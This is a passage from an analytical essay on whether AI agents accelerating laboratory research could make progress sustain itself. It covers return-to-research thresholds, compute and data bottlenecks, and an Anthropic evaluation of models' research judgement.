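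If the pace of progress rises as a power of staff productivity, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of 0.19 and Redwood's guess an exponent of 0.43. A 12-fold increase in productivity would then speed up progress by 1.6× or 2.9×. METR's 1.9× lies between the two, but the comparison is loose because the 12× comes from informal polls and interviews near the end of the period, while the 1.9× is an average over a year.

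### When would the loop sustain itself?

A feedback loop can speed up progress for a while and then fade, if each round of improvement adds less than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if staff and chips stopped growing. Their answer depends on three quantities:

- The return to research, which they take to be 1, so that 1% more research effort eventually raises training efficiency by 1%.
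- The effect of efficiency on capability. They estimate an elasticity of 6.5, which means that 1% more efficiency adds 0.065 points on Epoch's index.
- The effect of capability on research, meaning how much each extra point raises research effort.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three is greater than 1. Suppose that a laboratory raises its research effort by 1%, which eventually raises efficiency by 1% and the index by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15.4% more productive, those 0.065 points raise research effort by another 1%, and the cycle repeats at the same strength. The threshold is therefore a productivity gain of about 15% per point (1/6.5). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on the index than Opus 4.7.

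Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from Anthropic's survey. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose 4× over those 16 points, each point raised it by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), though the survey asked about a different model, Mythos Preview. By the same arithmetic, an extra 1% of research effort leads to another 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. A loop of this strength would more than double the effect of any outside push, but it would not keep accelerating without one.

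The threshold depends heavily on the return to research. Ho's best guess that efficiency grows 10× a year implies a return of about 2.1 if research effort grows 3× a year. Cunningham and colleagues list Ho's figure but do not use it in their calibration. Using it would cut the threshold to 1/(2.1 × 6.5), or about 7%, so an effect of 9% would be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. But research effort has probably grown faster than 3× a year too, especially since laboratories began to spend heavily on agents. Faster growth in effort lowers the implied return and raises the threshold.

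| Growth of efficiency per year | Growth of research effort per year | Return to research | Threshold per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3× | 5× | 0.68 | 23% |
| 3× | 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10× | 5× | 1.4 | 11% |
| 10× | 3× | 2.1 | 7% |

The 9% is probably also too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overestimated their gains, and if the true uplift was 2×, the effect was only 4.4% per point. Staff productivity is also only part of research effort, because experiments need compute however fast people work. If staff count for a third of research effort, making them 4 times as productive multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, which is about 3% per point and well below every threshold in the table.

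On the other hand, the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the later points may have been worth more than the earlier ones. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But the newest polls don't clearly show such an increase. Before the acceleration, Anthropic's models gained about 15.5 points a year on its index, so at 1.9 times that pace they would gain about 10 points in four months. If self-reported productivity doubled over 10 points, each point raised it by about 7%.

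A calculation based on spending gives an even lower figure. By older estimates, one extra point of capability has the same effect as 15 to 30% more compute for running agents. If agents take 10% of a laboratory's research budget, a point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3%. Even using the 30% estimate, agents would have to take about half of the budget for a point to raise research effort by 15%.

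Tadepalli reaches a less definite conclusion by separating the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it does per chip. Both have to improve quickly. If agents learn to do more tasks but do no more work per chip, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more work. If they do more work per chip but still can't do certain tasks, the rest of the research has to wait for people to do those tasks.

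Tadepalli compares efficiency growth of about 2.5× a year with research staff growth of about 2.4×, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. The return for the share of tasks is 3.45, based on an estimate that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. When Tadepalli varied the inputs across their plausible ranges, acceleration sustained itself in 49% of simulations, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, since it reflects ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. The model also leaves out experimental compute.

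### What could hold the loop back

The parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can become, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If agents make 80% of research work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole becomes only 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only 5 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this problem. Its agents write code faster than people can review it, and its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

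A surplus of ideas suggests that experimental compute may be a bottleneck. Agents need chips to test their ideas, and running the agents uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. But it also says that research progress at large scale depends mostly on how fast a laboratory can run experiments and how many it can run at once, which suggests that a shortage of chips would matter. A more convincing argument against a bottleneck is that agents can get more out of each chip, for example by making experiments run faster or catching mistakes before a long run starts. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but the details are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

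Agents may also improve some methods and leave others unchanged. Suppose that pre-training and post-training each take half of a model's training compute, and that agents find ways to reduce the compute used only in post-training. However many they find, total training compute can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part agents can't improve becomes the limit.

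Data could be that part, because if better data caused much of the past gain in efficiency, faster work on network designs will not replace it. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pre-training text gives a one-time boost, but that agents could help create training tasks for models. This should be easiest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Models might then become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other work. Even within research, they might find small gains more easily than major new ideas.

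Anthropic tested research judgement using 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer as better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because the researchers had chosen badly in all these cases, a good score doesn't show better judgement than the staff have overall. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judging model rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time.

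Anthropic replies that models may eventually acquire judgement, as they have other skills they once lacked. It adds that even if they never do, each person could direct many more projects by leaving the rest of the work to agents. That seems right as long as choosing a direction is quick and needs little new evidence. But choosing between two designs for the next large model may require trial runs that take weeks, and the researcher has to wait for them however many agents are available.
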